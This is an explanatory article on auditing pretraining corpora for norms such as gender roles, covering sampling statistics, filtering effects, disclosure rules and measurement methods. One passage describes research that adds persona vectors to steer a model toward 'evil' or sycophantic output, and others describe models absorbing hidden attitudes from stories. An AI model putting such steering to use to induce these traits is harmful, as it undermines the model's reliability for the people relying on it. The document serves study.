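# Auditing pretraining corpora for moral and social norms

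## What it means to audit training text for norms

Auditing a pretraining corpus for norms means measuring what a very large collection of text conveys about how people ought to act and who deserves respect, power or blame. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, first learns to produce text from this collection. Much of it comes from the web, but it also includes books, scientific papers and computer code. Few of its authors were writing for a machine, and the text contains their opinions about marriage, work, obedience and decency. An auditor studies the text itself rather than the finished model's behaviour.

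### From text to model

Developers build a model in stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They collect and clean text, pretrain on it to get a "base model", and then refine that model in post-training, using example answers and rewards for good output. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such run in full. The pretraining stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The next stage used another 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. A short stage on long documents came next, followed by post-training. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need more than 30,000 years to read the pretraining text alone.

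Pretraining is a guessing exercise. Given the start of a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability in future. The quantity that the algorithm reduces is the loss:

L = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is the token at position t, and the sum runs over the document. In an invented example, the words "a good wife should" occur 100 times in a corpus, followed by "obey" 60 times and by "speak" 40 times. A model given only those four words does best by assigning "obey" a probability of 0.6, for an average loss of 0.673 (using natural logarithms). The loss is 0.693 for an even split and 0.984 for a probability of 0.9 on "obey". So training pushes the model towards the proportions in the text, whether or not the writers approved of obedience.

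Real models use far more than four words of context. After a page of Victorian sermon the probability of "obey" should rise, and after a page of feminist pamphlet it should fall. To predict well, a model has to infer who is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a base model completing a story in which a woman asks an ex-colleague for a job reference, and he writes her a lukewarm one because he secretly wants the same job. Continuing the story requires some representation of what the man wants. The paper calls the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way "personas". On this account, a base model has no single view of marriage, because it can simulate many characters and the prompt determines which ones it simulates.

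Post-training then works on one character, the "Assistant". Developers supply dialogues between a user and the Assistant and adjust the model until the Assistant's replies are the ones they prefer. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains that, if this account is right, post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, and the Assistant's values come from those fragments. That would be one of the best reasons to audit a corpus, but it is still a hypothesis, and Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

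There is evidence that what a model learns early in pretraining can survive later training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model saved at 17 points during pretraining. They compared the model's internal activity when it wrote as, say, a cruel character and as a harmless one. Adding the difference, called a persona vector, to the model's activity made its output crueller. This already worked after 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from the base model still worked on the fully post-trained one. However, the result shows what a model can be pushed into, and is only weak evidence of what it does without that push. The four traits tested (evil, sycophantic, impolite, humorous) are also quite different from a social norm such as a view about wives.

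A model's values depend on post-training as well as on its pretraining corpus, because post-training can weaken a value the model has already learned. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) started from a model that had learned compassion for animals and scored 60.2% on 30 English test items. Further training on helpful answers lowered the score to 35.7%, while training on code resulted in a score of 65.2%, not significantly different from the original score.

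### Stated, depicted and presupposed norms

*About Norms and Causes* distinguishes two senses of the word "norm", an ideal and a common practice. "Most wives in the village obeyed" describes a practice, while "Wives should obey" expresses an ideal. The loss formula does not include this distinction, so the auditor has to draw it. Here, "normative content" means what a text conveys about the ideal, even when the wording mentions only the practice.

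A text can convey a norm in three ways. A *stated* norm is one the text asserts, as in "Wives should obey their husbands." A *depicted* norm is one that characters or groups follow or break, with consequences that invite a judgement, as when the obedient wife in a tale ends up happy and her headstrong sister is ruined. A *presupposed* norm is one the text takes for granted. "He lets his wife manage the accounts" makes sense only if the permission is his to give, though the sentence doesn't contain "should" or "obey". Linguists test for presupposition by negating the sentence, and "He doesn't let his wife manage the accounts" still implies that the decision is his.

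Presupposed norms are hard to count because they are often left unstated. *About Norms and Causes*, which studies texts about driving, starts from the observation that writers generally describe how a situation departs from the norm and leave out the norm itself. An accident report mentions the car that failed to brake, but not the many that braked. The paper proposes asking what caused the situation described, because the answer often reveals the norm. In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes (2020) similarly attached unspoken rules to everyday actions, linking "wanting to call cops on my neighbor" to the expectation that people report crimes. If this is how people write, then the more settled a norm is, the less often they state it. Frequent statements that wives must obey may therefore be a sign that wives in that period had begun to disobey.

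Langton (2015) argues in *How to Get a Norm from a Speech Act* that presupposition can also create norms, as well as reflect them. Listeners adjust to what a speaker takes for granted, so that an utterance "requires and thereby creates" a norm. One condition is that the speaker has authority, as a slave master or a doctor does. Pretraining applies no such condition, since every token counts equally towards the loss unless developers repeat or drop documents.

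*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) makes a related distinction between explicit norms, such as laws and proverbs, which a community can put into standard words, and implicit norms, which it can't. According to the theory, an explicit norm takes effect when its words are present and a predictive system completes the pattern, while an implicit norm takes effect because it is already built into the network that does the completing. This distinction doesn't coincide with the earlier one, because a novelist can presuppose a law, which is an explicit norm, throughout a book without quoting it.

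### Four sentences about a wife

Suppose an auditor wants to know how far a corpus supports the idea that wives should obey their husbands, and a search finds these sentences, which are invented for illustration.

| Where it stands | Sentence | What the writer does with the norm |
|---|---|---|
| A sermon | "A wife must obey her husband, for so God ordered the household." | Asserts it |
| A novel | "'A wife must obey her husband,' said Sir Jasper, and he locked the door." | Gives it to the villain |
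| A history book | "The magistrates believed that a wife must obey her husband." | Reports that others held it |
| A joke | "A wife must obey her husband, and mine has told me what to order." | Makes fun of it, perhaps fondly |

All four contain the same six words in a row, so a word count treats them alike, and this distorts the auditor's summary. A stance score is the number of supporting items minus the number of opposing items, divided by their sum, so it runs from −1 to 1. Counting every hit as support gives 4/4, or 1, the highest possible score. A human reader would count the sermon as support and the villain as opposition, and would leave the historian out. If the joke mocks the norm, the score is (1 − 2)/3, about −0.33. If the joke teases without challenging the norm, the score is (2 − 1)/3, about 0.33. Leaving the joke out gives 0. The search also missed "He lets his wife manage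 the accounts".

Philosophers describe part of this problem with the use–mention distinction, under which the preacher uses the words and the historian mentions them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) finds that software that misses this distinction is more likely to label posts as harmful when they quote a hateful claim in order to answer it. An audit with the same defect would count critics of obedience as advocates of it.

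The joke is a different kind of problem, because careful readers may disagree about it without any of them being wrong. Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Computational Hermeneutics* that several valid interpretations of a cultural object can coexist, and they object to treating culture as one more variable to measure. An auditor can't fully accept that objection, because an audit requires measurement, but can report how much the score changes with the interpretation. In this tiny case, it changes from −0.33 to 0.33.

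Experiments with fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset, suggest that whether a preacher or a villain voices a norm affects what a model learns from it. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) put the same target sentences into four frames: the model's own reply, the thought of a person named Sam, a thought record that the model keeps about itself, and a sample entry on a therapy worksheet. Effects differed even between the two first-person frames, with the thought record weaker than the replies by 8.2, 6.4 and 6.9 points in the three models.

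Models can also pick up traits from fiction, and which traits they pick up depends on the characters who have them. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on short stories in which helpful characters had one odd habit (talking about bees when told not to do something) and dismissive characters had another (talking about crows). In ordinary chats afterwards, the Assistant picked up the habit of the helpful characters, whom it resembles. In another experiment, the helper in each story gave good advice on spreadsheets, and only the narrator's descriptions of body language hinted that the helper disliked them. The researchers removed every story that stated the preference outright, but the Assistant still became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. A model can therefore learn an attitude from text that never states it. Both studies trained on small, concentrated datasets, and it is unknown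 how much of the effect carries over to trillions of mixed tokens.

### What the humanities have to do with it

Digital humanities is the use of computers to study literature, history and other parts of the cultural record. Its practitioners have more material than they can read. The HathiTrust Digital Library holds over 18 million digitised books, and the historian Miguel Escobar Varela is adapting a language model to transcribe a hundred years of Malay-language newspapers. Klein, Martin and colleagues (2026) mention both in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, and argue that scale doesn't replace knowledge of each particular case. To interpret Claude McKay's *Constab Ballads*, a 1912 book of poems in Jamaican dialect, a scholar has to know the dialect as McKay wrote it, Caribbean history and the book's printing history.

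An auditor of training text is in much the same position. There is too much text to read, and the people who wrote it had their own views, which they could express through irony, quotation and fiction. The text that survives is also only what institutions chose to keep.

In *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024) treat pretraining corpora as informal archives. Archivists judge whether a document is worth preserving, which they call appraisal. Desai and colleagues argue that corpus builders do the same thing when they filter, mostly by algorithm and mostly without explaining why. For example, OpenAI's WebText took web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with an approval score of at least 3. Other builders score pages by their similarity to text such as Wikipedia. Such filters select against writing from "poorer, less educated, rural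 areas".

Filters against offensive language also involve value judgements. The builders of C4, a popular corpus of web pages, excluded any document containing a word from a list of "bad words". A later investigation found that the list did a poor job of removing harmful language and disproportionately removed text mentioning sexual minorities, as well as text in African American English and Hispanic-aligned English. Such filters can skew an audit of norms. For example, a rule against swearing would keep a sermon on obedience but delete a furious reply that contained swear words.

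Desai and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with archives has limits. Archivists record a document's provenance, meaning where it came from and in what context, while most pretraining corpora carry little or no such information. This hurts a norms audit more than most kinds of study, because knowing that a sentence comes from a sermon helps a great deal in reading it correctly, and a corpus may include only the sentence. Corpus builders also have a different aim from archivists: they judge text mainly by how well the resulting model performs, so the moral content of the collection is largely a by-product.

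Klein and colleagues argue that better choices cannot produce a corpus that represents everyone, and they advise researchers to "abandon the chase". Their reason goes beyond practical difficulty. Some people never had the means to write, others wrote but nobody kept the pages, and no statistical correction can recover what they would have said. Archival scholars call such gaps "silences". Klein and colleagues want researchers to mark them and describe the perspective that a dataset encodes.

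A corpus does not seem to represent people in general, but a random sample of its documents can represent the corpus itself, and the auditor can state the margin of error. The findings apply only to that collection as it was filtered, so the auditor can't use them to say what "society" or "humanity" thinks about wives.

### Three questions to keep apart

These audits resemble two other kinds of research, so researchers can easily answer one question and report the result as the answer to another.

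- What does the corpus contain? The evidence is the text itself, and the result is a description, such as the share of passages about marriage that endorse obedience.
- What does the model learn from it? This takes a trained model, and preferably two models whose training text differs in one known respect.
- Which documents caused a given behaviour? Here the researcher starts from something the model did and works back to the text, for example with influence functions, which estimate how an output would change if one training example had slightly less weight.

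In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) knew exactly what their training text contained, but that was not enough to determine what the models would say. They built post-training corpora from survey questions on which two demographic groups disagree, and varied the share of examples giving one group's majority answer from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. When the models answered directly, their answers on the questions covered in training were more lopsided than the corpus under all five training recipes. When the models reasoned first, their answers stayed close to the corpus proportions. The training recipe affected the exaggeration more than the choice of model or demographic attribute did. The experiment used post-training on deliberately narrow data, and pretraining may well behave differently.

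Claims about causes need their own evidence for a similar reason. A model that advises wives to defer to their husbands might have learned this from a million scattered sermons or from a few hundred pages of question-and-answer marriage advice, the format in which users later address it. An auditor can't tell which from corpus totals, and finding the influential pages doesn't establish whether they are typical of the corpus.

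## Getting access to a corpus and drawing a sample

Auditors need the documents themselves to study a corpus's norms, but the companies behind the best-known models don't release them. Auditors therefore work mostly on corpora that research groups and a few smaller developers have published.

### Corpora that outsiders can read

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes the data for its Olmo models: Dolma for the first generation, a new mix for OLMo 2, and Dolma 3 for Olmo 3. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied three open model families but could get post-training data for only one, Olmo 3. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists seven sources for the OLMo 2 mix: web pages, academic papers, science preprints, mathematical web pages, proofs and code, Wikipedia with Wikibooks, and software from GitHub. None of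 them is a collection of novels or newspapers, so most of the fiction in this mix probably came from ordinary web pages.

The Pile, an older mix used to train the Pythia models, has shrunk since its release. Books3, a large set of digitised books in the Pile, went offline after a copyright takedown (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025, *Common Corpus*). Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024), in *What's In My Big Data?*, counted 210.6 million documents in the Pile, but Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, could use only the non-copyrighted parts, about 140 million documents. Anyone auditing Pythia today can't read everything the models learned from, and the missing text includes books, where one would expect to find many depicted norms.

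| Corpus | Size | Contents | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 4.05 terabytes | Mostly web pages, plus code and mathematics | Open, with separate datasets for later training stages |
| The Pile | 210.6 million documents originally | Web pages, books, papers, code | Only the non-copyrighted parts remain |
| RefinedWeb | 968 million documents | Web pages | Open |
| FineWeb | 48.6 billion documents | Web pages | Open, as is FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages |
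| Common Corpus | About 2 trillion tokens | Public-domain and openly licensed text | Open, with licence and language recorded |

Common Corpus differs most from the other corpora. Langlais and colleagues compared it with the 1,000 largest web domains in FineWeb and found that less than 2% of pages overlapped. Its cultural collection is out of copyright, so much of it dates from the 18th and 19th centuries. Its passages about wives are therefore a poor guide to those in a web corpus.

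### What companies disclose

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports for descriptions of how developers filtered out harmful text. The reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 didn't mention any such filter. Google's report on Gemma covered the subject in a short, general paragraph.

The EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official template, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline". The duty began on 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect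 AI models, block market access* (2026). Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Compliance has been slow. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summary from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It scored the five documents it found against 242 criteria. The Swiss model Apertus scored highest, with 92.9% for transparency. Microsoft's document for Phi-4, which may not have been meant as an official summary, got 33.3%. Its answer to the template's question about the use of public data was that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

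By the start of enforcement, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* covered many more summaries, including some from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral, though the lab found some of the pages only by accident. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra among the models whose summaries the lab couldn't find.

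Even a perfect summary would be of limited use to a norms audit. The six-page template covers the kinds of data (text, images and so on), the sources (public datasets, private datasets, scraped pages, user data, synthetic data) and how the provider handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content. Maynard, a blogger who compared the summaries, points out that providers give sizes only in broad bands. So a reader can learn that a company trained on its users' conversations, but not how much marriage advice they contained, and can't draw a sample.

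An audit of open corpora might be able to stand in for an audit of closed ones. Ceron and colleagues measured the stance of four open pretraining corpora on eight policy issues and found that all four leaned the same way on every issue, with an average correlation of 0.96. If closed corpora are also mostly open web text, they may lean the same way. But companies also license private data, and nobody outside can check how much that matters.

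### Documents, sentences or tokens

After obtaining a corpus, the auditor has to decide what to count, and the choice can change the answer to even a simple question, such as which website contributes most. Elazar and colleagues found that the *New York Times* contributed the most documents to C4, the corpus of filtered web pages, but Google's patent archive contributed the most tokens.

Document lengths vary enormously. The longest document in the Pile is an encyclopaedia of the social sciences with 28 million tokens, about 20,000 times the average, and some documents are empty. In an invented corpus of 99 web pages with 400 tokens each and one novel with 100,000, the novel is 1% of the documents and 72% of the tokens. A uniform sample of documents will nearly always miss the novel, although most of the training signal comes from it.

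The document is a sensible unit for studying what writers publish, but tokens are better for studying what the model trained on, because the loss adds up over tokens. The auditor can pick tokens at random and judge the passage around each one, which selects documents in proportion to their length. Sentences are convenient because a stated norm usually fits in one, but an auditor who saw only the villain's sentence from the previous section could not tell that he is a villain.

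Sentences from one document also resemble each other. If an auditor takes m sentences from each document, and ρ is the correlation between sentences in the same document, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten sentences per document and a correlation of 0.3, that factor is 3.7, so 10,000 sentences carry about as much information as 2,700 independent ones. Taking one passage from each of many documents is usually better.

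### Drawing at random

Ceron and colleagues used reservoir sampling, which draws a uniform random sample in a single pass through a corpus without needing to know its size in advance. The program keeps the first N documents, then adds each later document i to the sample with probability N/i, replacing one of the current N at random. A document already in the sample therefore survives this step with probability 1 − (N/i)(1/N), or (i − 1)/i. If its chance of being in the sample was N/(i − 1) before the step, it is N/i afterwards, the same as for the new document, so all documents read so far are equally likely to be in the sample.

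They set the sample size at 500,000 for Dolma 3 and 200,000 for most of the other datasets. They left out the code and mathematics subsets and then removed text that wasn't in English, which reduced the Dolma 3 sample to 473,837. Their percentages for Dolma 3 therefore describe only its English prose. Calculating a share of the whole corpus requires adding the excluded parts back to the denominator.

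For a share p measured on n randomly drawn documents, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose a category turns up in 4.2% of a random sample of 300,000 documents. The standard error is √(0.042 × 0.958/300,000) ≈ 0.00037, or about 0.04 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.13% to 4.27%. The formula doesn't include the size of the corpus, so as long as the sample is a small part of the whole, 300,000 documents give about the same precision for a corpus of three billion documents as for one of thirty million. The interval covers only sampling error. If a machine labels the documents, its errors can easily be larger.

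Suppose that one document in 100,000 says that wives must obey. A random sample of 300,000 documents should contain about three of them, and one such sample in twenty would contain none. An auditor who finds exactly three can say only that the true rate lies somewhere between 0.2 and 2.9 per 100,000, and a stance score from three items can take just four values (−1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1). Measuring the score to within about 0.1 takes around 400 relevant documents, and therefore a random sample of 40 million. At the same rate, about 25,000 of the 2.5 billion documents in the original Dolma would state the norm.

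The formula also assumes that documents are drawn independently. Deas and colleagues measured how much African American Language (the variety of English used by many, but not all, African Americans) appears in 12 corpora, and they sampled whole files from the four largest. For RedPajama-v2, they sampled 176 million documents and estimated a share of 0.18%, plus or minus 0.09 percentage points at 99% confidence. That margin is about a hundred times wider than independent draws of that many documents would give, probably because documents stored in the same file resemble one another. Downloading whole files is much easier than downloading scattered documents, but an auditor who does so should calculate the error from the differences between files.

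### Searching by keyword

An auditor needs a search tool to find norms as rare as the one about obedient wives. Elazar and colleagues built What's In My Big Data, software that searches corpora and counts what they contain. It searches with an index that lists the documents containing each word, so a query such as "wife" AND "obey" returns matches without rereading the corpus. To count, it splits a corpus into pieces, counts in each piece and adds up the results. The team ran it on ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes, using one large computer for the counting. There are too many possible long phrases to keep a separate counter for each in memory, so different phrases sometimes share one. This can inflate the totals, which matters most for rare phrases.

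A keyword search finds only passages that contain the words the auditor chose. A search for "wife" and "obey" misses passages that assume wives should obey without saying so, as well as those that use older spellings, slang or dialect. Since settled norms often go unstated, a keyword search will tend to overrepresent the norms that people were arguing about.

Hits can also be wrong. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested a list of hateful terms from the database HateBase, and "married to" and "of white" were among the five entries that matched most often in ordinary web pages. An audit of marriage that relied on such a list would produce badly wrong results, and only reading a sample of the hits would reveal the problem.

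To estimate how much a keyword search misses, an auditor can sample both the documents it returns and the documents it doesn't. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents and a query returns 50,000. The auditor reads 500 random hits and finds that 60% concern the norm, which implies about 30,000 relevant documents. The auditor then reads 10,000 random documents that the query did *not* return and finds none that are relevant. Finding zero in a sample of n is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3/n. The search could therefore have missed about 300,000 relevant documents, ten times as many as it found. Even reading 100,000 non-hits without finding a relevant one would only lower that bound to 30,000. Keyword search therefore works well for comparing hits with one another, for example to see whether more of them endorse obedience or attack it, but poorly for estimating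 how common a norm is.

### Weighting by what the model saw

Developers repeat some sources and use only part of others, so the files on a server are an imperfect record of training. For each source s, let Tₛ be its number of tokens and eₛ the number of times the model passed over them. The source's share of training is

wₛ = eₛTₛ / Σ eⱼTⱼ

and the auditor multiplies each source's result by this weight before adding up. In an invented case, a corpus has 900 billion tokens of web text, seen once, and 100 billion tokens of books, seen three times. If 20% of the marriage passages on the web endorse obedience and 50% of those in books do, and such passages are equally dense in both, the files contain 23% endorsement and the model saw 27.5%.

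The weights can differ between models trained on the same files. According to *OLMo-Detect*, the two smallest OLMo 2 models were trained on their mix once, the 13-billion-parameter model about 1.2 times and the 32-billion-parameter model about 1.5 times. This repetition shifts the shares within the mix unless the developers chose the repeated part at random. For the middle stage of Olmo 3's training, Ettinger and colleagues used all 10.7 billion tokens of one mathematics set but only 10 billion of the 21.4 billion tokens in a code set.

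An auditor also has to decide whether to keep duplicate documents. More than 60% of the documents in the Pile and about 50% of those in RedPajama are duplicates. The Pile has so many mainly because its builders deliberately repeated some sources. Auditors should remove duplicates if they want to know what people wrote, but keep them if they want to know what the model was trained on, unless the developer removed them before training.

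Training stages need separate samples. The example dialogues used to fine-tune Olmo 3 take up 3 gigabytes, against 4.05 terabytes for Dolma 3, so in a pooled sample they would all but vanish. They are also quite different in content. Ceron and colleagues had a classifier label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral:

| Olmo 3 training stage | Documents sampled | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
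|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Middle stage | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Fine-tuning on example dialogues | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Training on preferred answers | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Political text is rarer after pretraining but much more one-sided. An auditor who sampled only Dolma 3 would get the direction of the imbalance right but badly understate its size in the data used last in training. It is better to report the four rows separately, because a fine-tuning token probably doesn't have the same effect as a pretraining token, which leaves no obvious way to merge the rows into one number.

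### Dates, authors and genres

A historian studying obedience in old newspapers usually knows the title, the date and often the writer, but only five of the ten corpora that Elazar and colleagues examined recorded even the web address of each document. An address may identify a newspaper or a church, but it doesn't distinguish a sermon from the comments beneath it, and a page posted in 2019 may reproduce a text from 1850. Common Corpus includes a creation year in its metadata, though documents are difficult to date reliably.

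For an audit of norms, genre may be the worst loss. To test what novels add to training text, Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, trained two copies of BERT, an influential 2018 model that learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. One copy was trained on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels from the self-publishing site Smashwords, roughly the original BERT's mixture. On unseen novels, the Wikipedia copy predicted 54% of hidden words correctly and the mixed copy 66%. On unseen Wikipedia articles, the mixed copy did slightly worse, at 63% against 65%, which is unsurprising since it was trained on less Wikipedia.

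The detailed results are more useful to an auditor than the totals. Even on Wikipedia articles, the mixed copy was better at words such as "you", "she", "him", "want", "know", "could" and "would". When the researchers had each copy generate 50 sentences, the Wikipedia copy wrote about elections, hockey leagues and nesting birds. About half of the mixed copy's sentences contained dialogue, and another quarter described a character's thoughts or actions.

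Roland and So then looked for the passages in unseen novels where training on fiction had improved the guesses most, taking one passage from each of 50 authors. Every passage had several characters, and nearly all included at least one man and one woman. In one, from a romance, a woman in a hospital bed tells a man to go and rest, and he clenches his jaw, "a telltale sign he wanted to argue", but leaves. The passage shows who gives way to whom without stating a rule about men and women. Roland and So conclude that gender in these passages appears mainly in how men and women exert power over each other in moments of crisis, which a count of male and female characters would miss.

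This small study of an old model suggests that models learn different things from fiction than from an encyclopaedia. It doesn't show that BERT adopted the norms of romance novels, and its 50 passages are extreme cases by design. It also suggests that an auditor should look for norms in what characters do to each other in a novel, but in what the author asserts in a sermon. Without genre labels, the auditor can at least report results by source and read enough of each source to know roughly what it contains.

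### What the filters removed

The builders of a corpus discard a great deal of text before an auditor sees it. Stranisci and Hardmeier measured how this filtering affects mentions of different groups of people. They took five samples of about 103,000 documents each from a 2024 release of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages behind most open corpora. In each sample they found about 128,000 mentions of people they could match to a database of gender and origin. They then applied seven filters modelled on ones developers have used. The table gives the percentage of mentions each filter removed; "post-colonial" is the researchers' term for people from former colonies and for certain minorities in Western countries.

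| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad words" list used for C4 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| HateBase list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective (toxicity classifier) | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| FastText (toxicity classifier) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check (toxicity classifier) | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
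| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

Every harm filter removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men of the same origin, except in one case, where the rates were equal. Pornography is part of the reason. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, though it wasn't among the most common before filtering. The quality filters removed far more text, and more mentions of men than of women.

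Quality filters were also poor at removing harmful text. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences, but more than 90% of those that the harm filters had flagged. The Reddit-based filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Both filters therefore raised the share of flagged sentences in the corpus. The harm filters were inconsistent with each other, since profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText did.

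The people in this study all have Wikipedia pages, so the numbers may not hold for less well-known wives and husbands. Counting mentions also doesn't directly measure norms. Still, a corpus filtered for sexual content will contain fewer women in one particular role, so an auditor who finds few such passages may be seeing the effect of the filter.

Deas and colleagues found a similar effect for African American Language, using a classifier to find documents written in it. Such documents made up between 0.007% (RedPajama) and 0.18% (RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered pool) of the corpora, and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, which they used as a strict baseline. A random sample of 300,000 documents would contain about 540 of them if drawn from RedPajama-v2, 21 if drawn from RedPajama, and three if drawn from FineWeb-Edu. Of the 16 automatic filters they tested on text from RedPajama-v2, 13 were more likely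 to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans.

C4 exists with and without its "bad words" filter, so an auditor can compare the two versions directly. The filter removed about 8% of all documents (from 395 million to 365 million), but 37% of those classified as African American Language (from 447,032 to 280,604).

These counts are rough. Three native speakers with training in linguistics checked 1,054 of the C4 texts. Even among texts classified with at least 90% confidence, they found features of the variety in only 23%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Of the texts from filtered C4 that had such features, the readers thought 51% were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the style. About 12% of the documents the classifier picked out in filtered C4 shared long runs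 of words with hip-hop lyrics.

An auditor who wanted to know what this text conveys about marriage or authority would be reading largely songs, advertisements and imitations. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the ordinary conversation is mostly missing from the corpus. Where a builder has published both the filtered and unfiltered versions, as with C4, the auditor can at least run the same measurement on each to see how much the filter changes the result.

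## Measuring gender roles in text

After sampling a corpus, an auditor can examine how it portrays the work, temperament and behaviour of men and women. Researchers measure this in three main ways. The easiest is to count which words appear near each other. The second uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise the contexts of each word. Embeddings use more of the text but are harder to check. The third, used by literary scholars, is to identify the characters in a story and collect the words that describe each one.

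### Counting nearby words

Two words co-occur when they appear in the same sentence, document or window of, say, ten words. To measure the gender associations of "engineer", the auditor lists some male words ("he", "man", "father") and female words ("she", "woman", "mother"), finds every use of "engineer" and counts the gendered words around it. With M male and F female words, the score is a pair of proportions:

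p(male) = M/(M + F) and p(female) = F/(M + F)

The total variation distance measures how far these proportions are from an even split. It is half the sum of the absolute differences:

D = ½(|p(male) − 0.5| + |p(female) − 0.5|)

Suppose 900 male and 100 female words appear near "engineer". The proportions are 0.9 and 0.1, so the distance from an even split is ½(0.4 + 0.4), or 0.4. It ranges from 0, when the proportions are equal, to 0.5, when all the gendered words are of one gender. A job with 100 male and 900 female words nearby also gets 0.4, so the auditor should report the proportions as well.

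Sometimes the corpus's own gender proportions are a better baseline than an even split. If writers mention men more often than women, so that 70% of all gendered words in the corpus are male, even "Tuesday" will probably have a distance of about 0.2 from an even split. Measured against the corpus's proportions of 0.7 and 0.3, the distance for "engineer" falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The original 0.4 is the full imbalance around the word in a model's training data, and 0.2 of that is particular to engineers.

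Rare words also get inflated distances. If writers use male and female words equally often around a job title, but the sample contains only ten of these words, chance alone produces an average distance of about 0.12. With 1,000 words, it produces about 0.013. A ranking of jobs by distance will therefore tend to put rarely mentioned jobs at the top unless the auditor sets a minimum count.

Counting gendered words near occupations works best for detecting what writers take for granted. Someone who calls an unnamed engineer "he" presupposes that engineers are usually men, but doesn't necessarily think they *should* be. Stated norms can even push the score the wrong way. "No woman should be an engineer" puts a female word near "engineer", which makes the corpus look more balanced. "The engineer kissed his wife" adds one male and one female word, though the engineer is probably a man.

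Looking only at the word after a pronoun avoids some of these errors. Ms. Magazine's *Decoding Sex in the Humanities* (2019) describes an MIT project that did this for novels. In novels by men, the verbs most likely to follow "she" included "cried", "replied", "answered", "laughed" and "murmured". These results are closer to a depicted norm because they concern what women in the stories do.

Of the three methods, researchers have clearly used only co-occurrence on a pretraining corpus, in a study comparing occupations in Dolma with the output of OLMo models. The method needs some adjustments for web text. Much of that text is in the first or second person, and "I'm an engineer" contains no gendered word, so the score describes only people mentioned in the third person. Adding first names to the lists gives more matches, but "Grace", "Mark" and "Will" are also ordinary words. A footer that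 a company repeats on a million pages can outweigh all the other matches. Reading a hundred random matches for each occupation takes an afternoon and will usually expose these problems.

### Gender as a direction among word vectors

A word can have a gendered meaning without often appearing near "he" or "she". Word embeddings can detect this because they represent each word as a vector, a list of usually about 300 numbers, and words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, explain how word2vec, the most widely used algorithm at the time, learns these vectors. It moves a window of several words through the text and adjusts the vectors to predict the middle word from its neighbours or the neighbours from the middle word. "Doctor" and "lawyer" end up with similar vectors if both often appear near "work" or "job", even if they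 never appear together.

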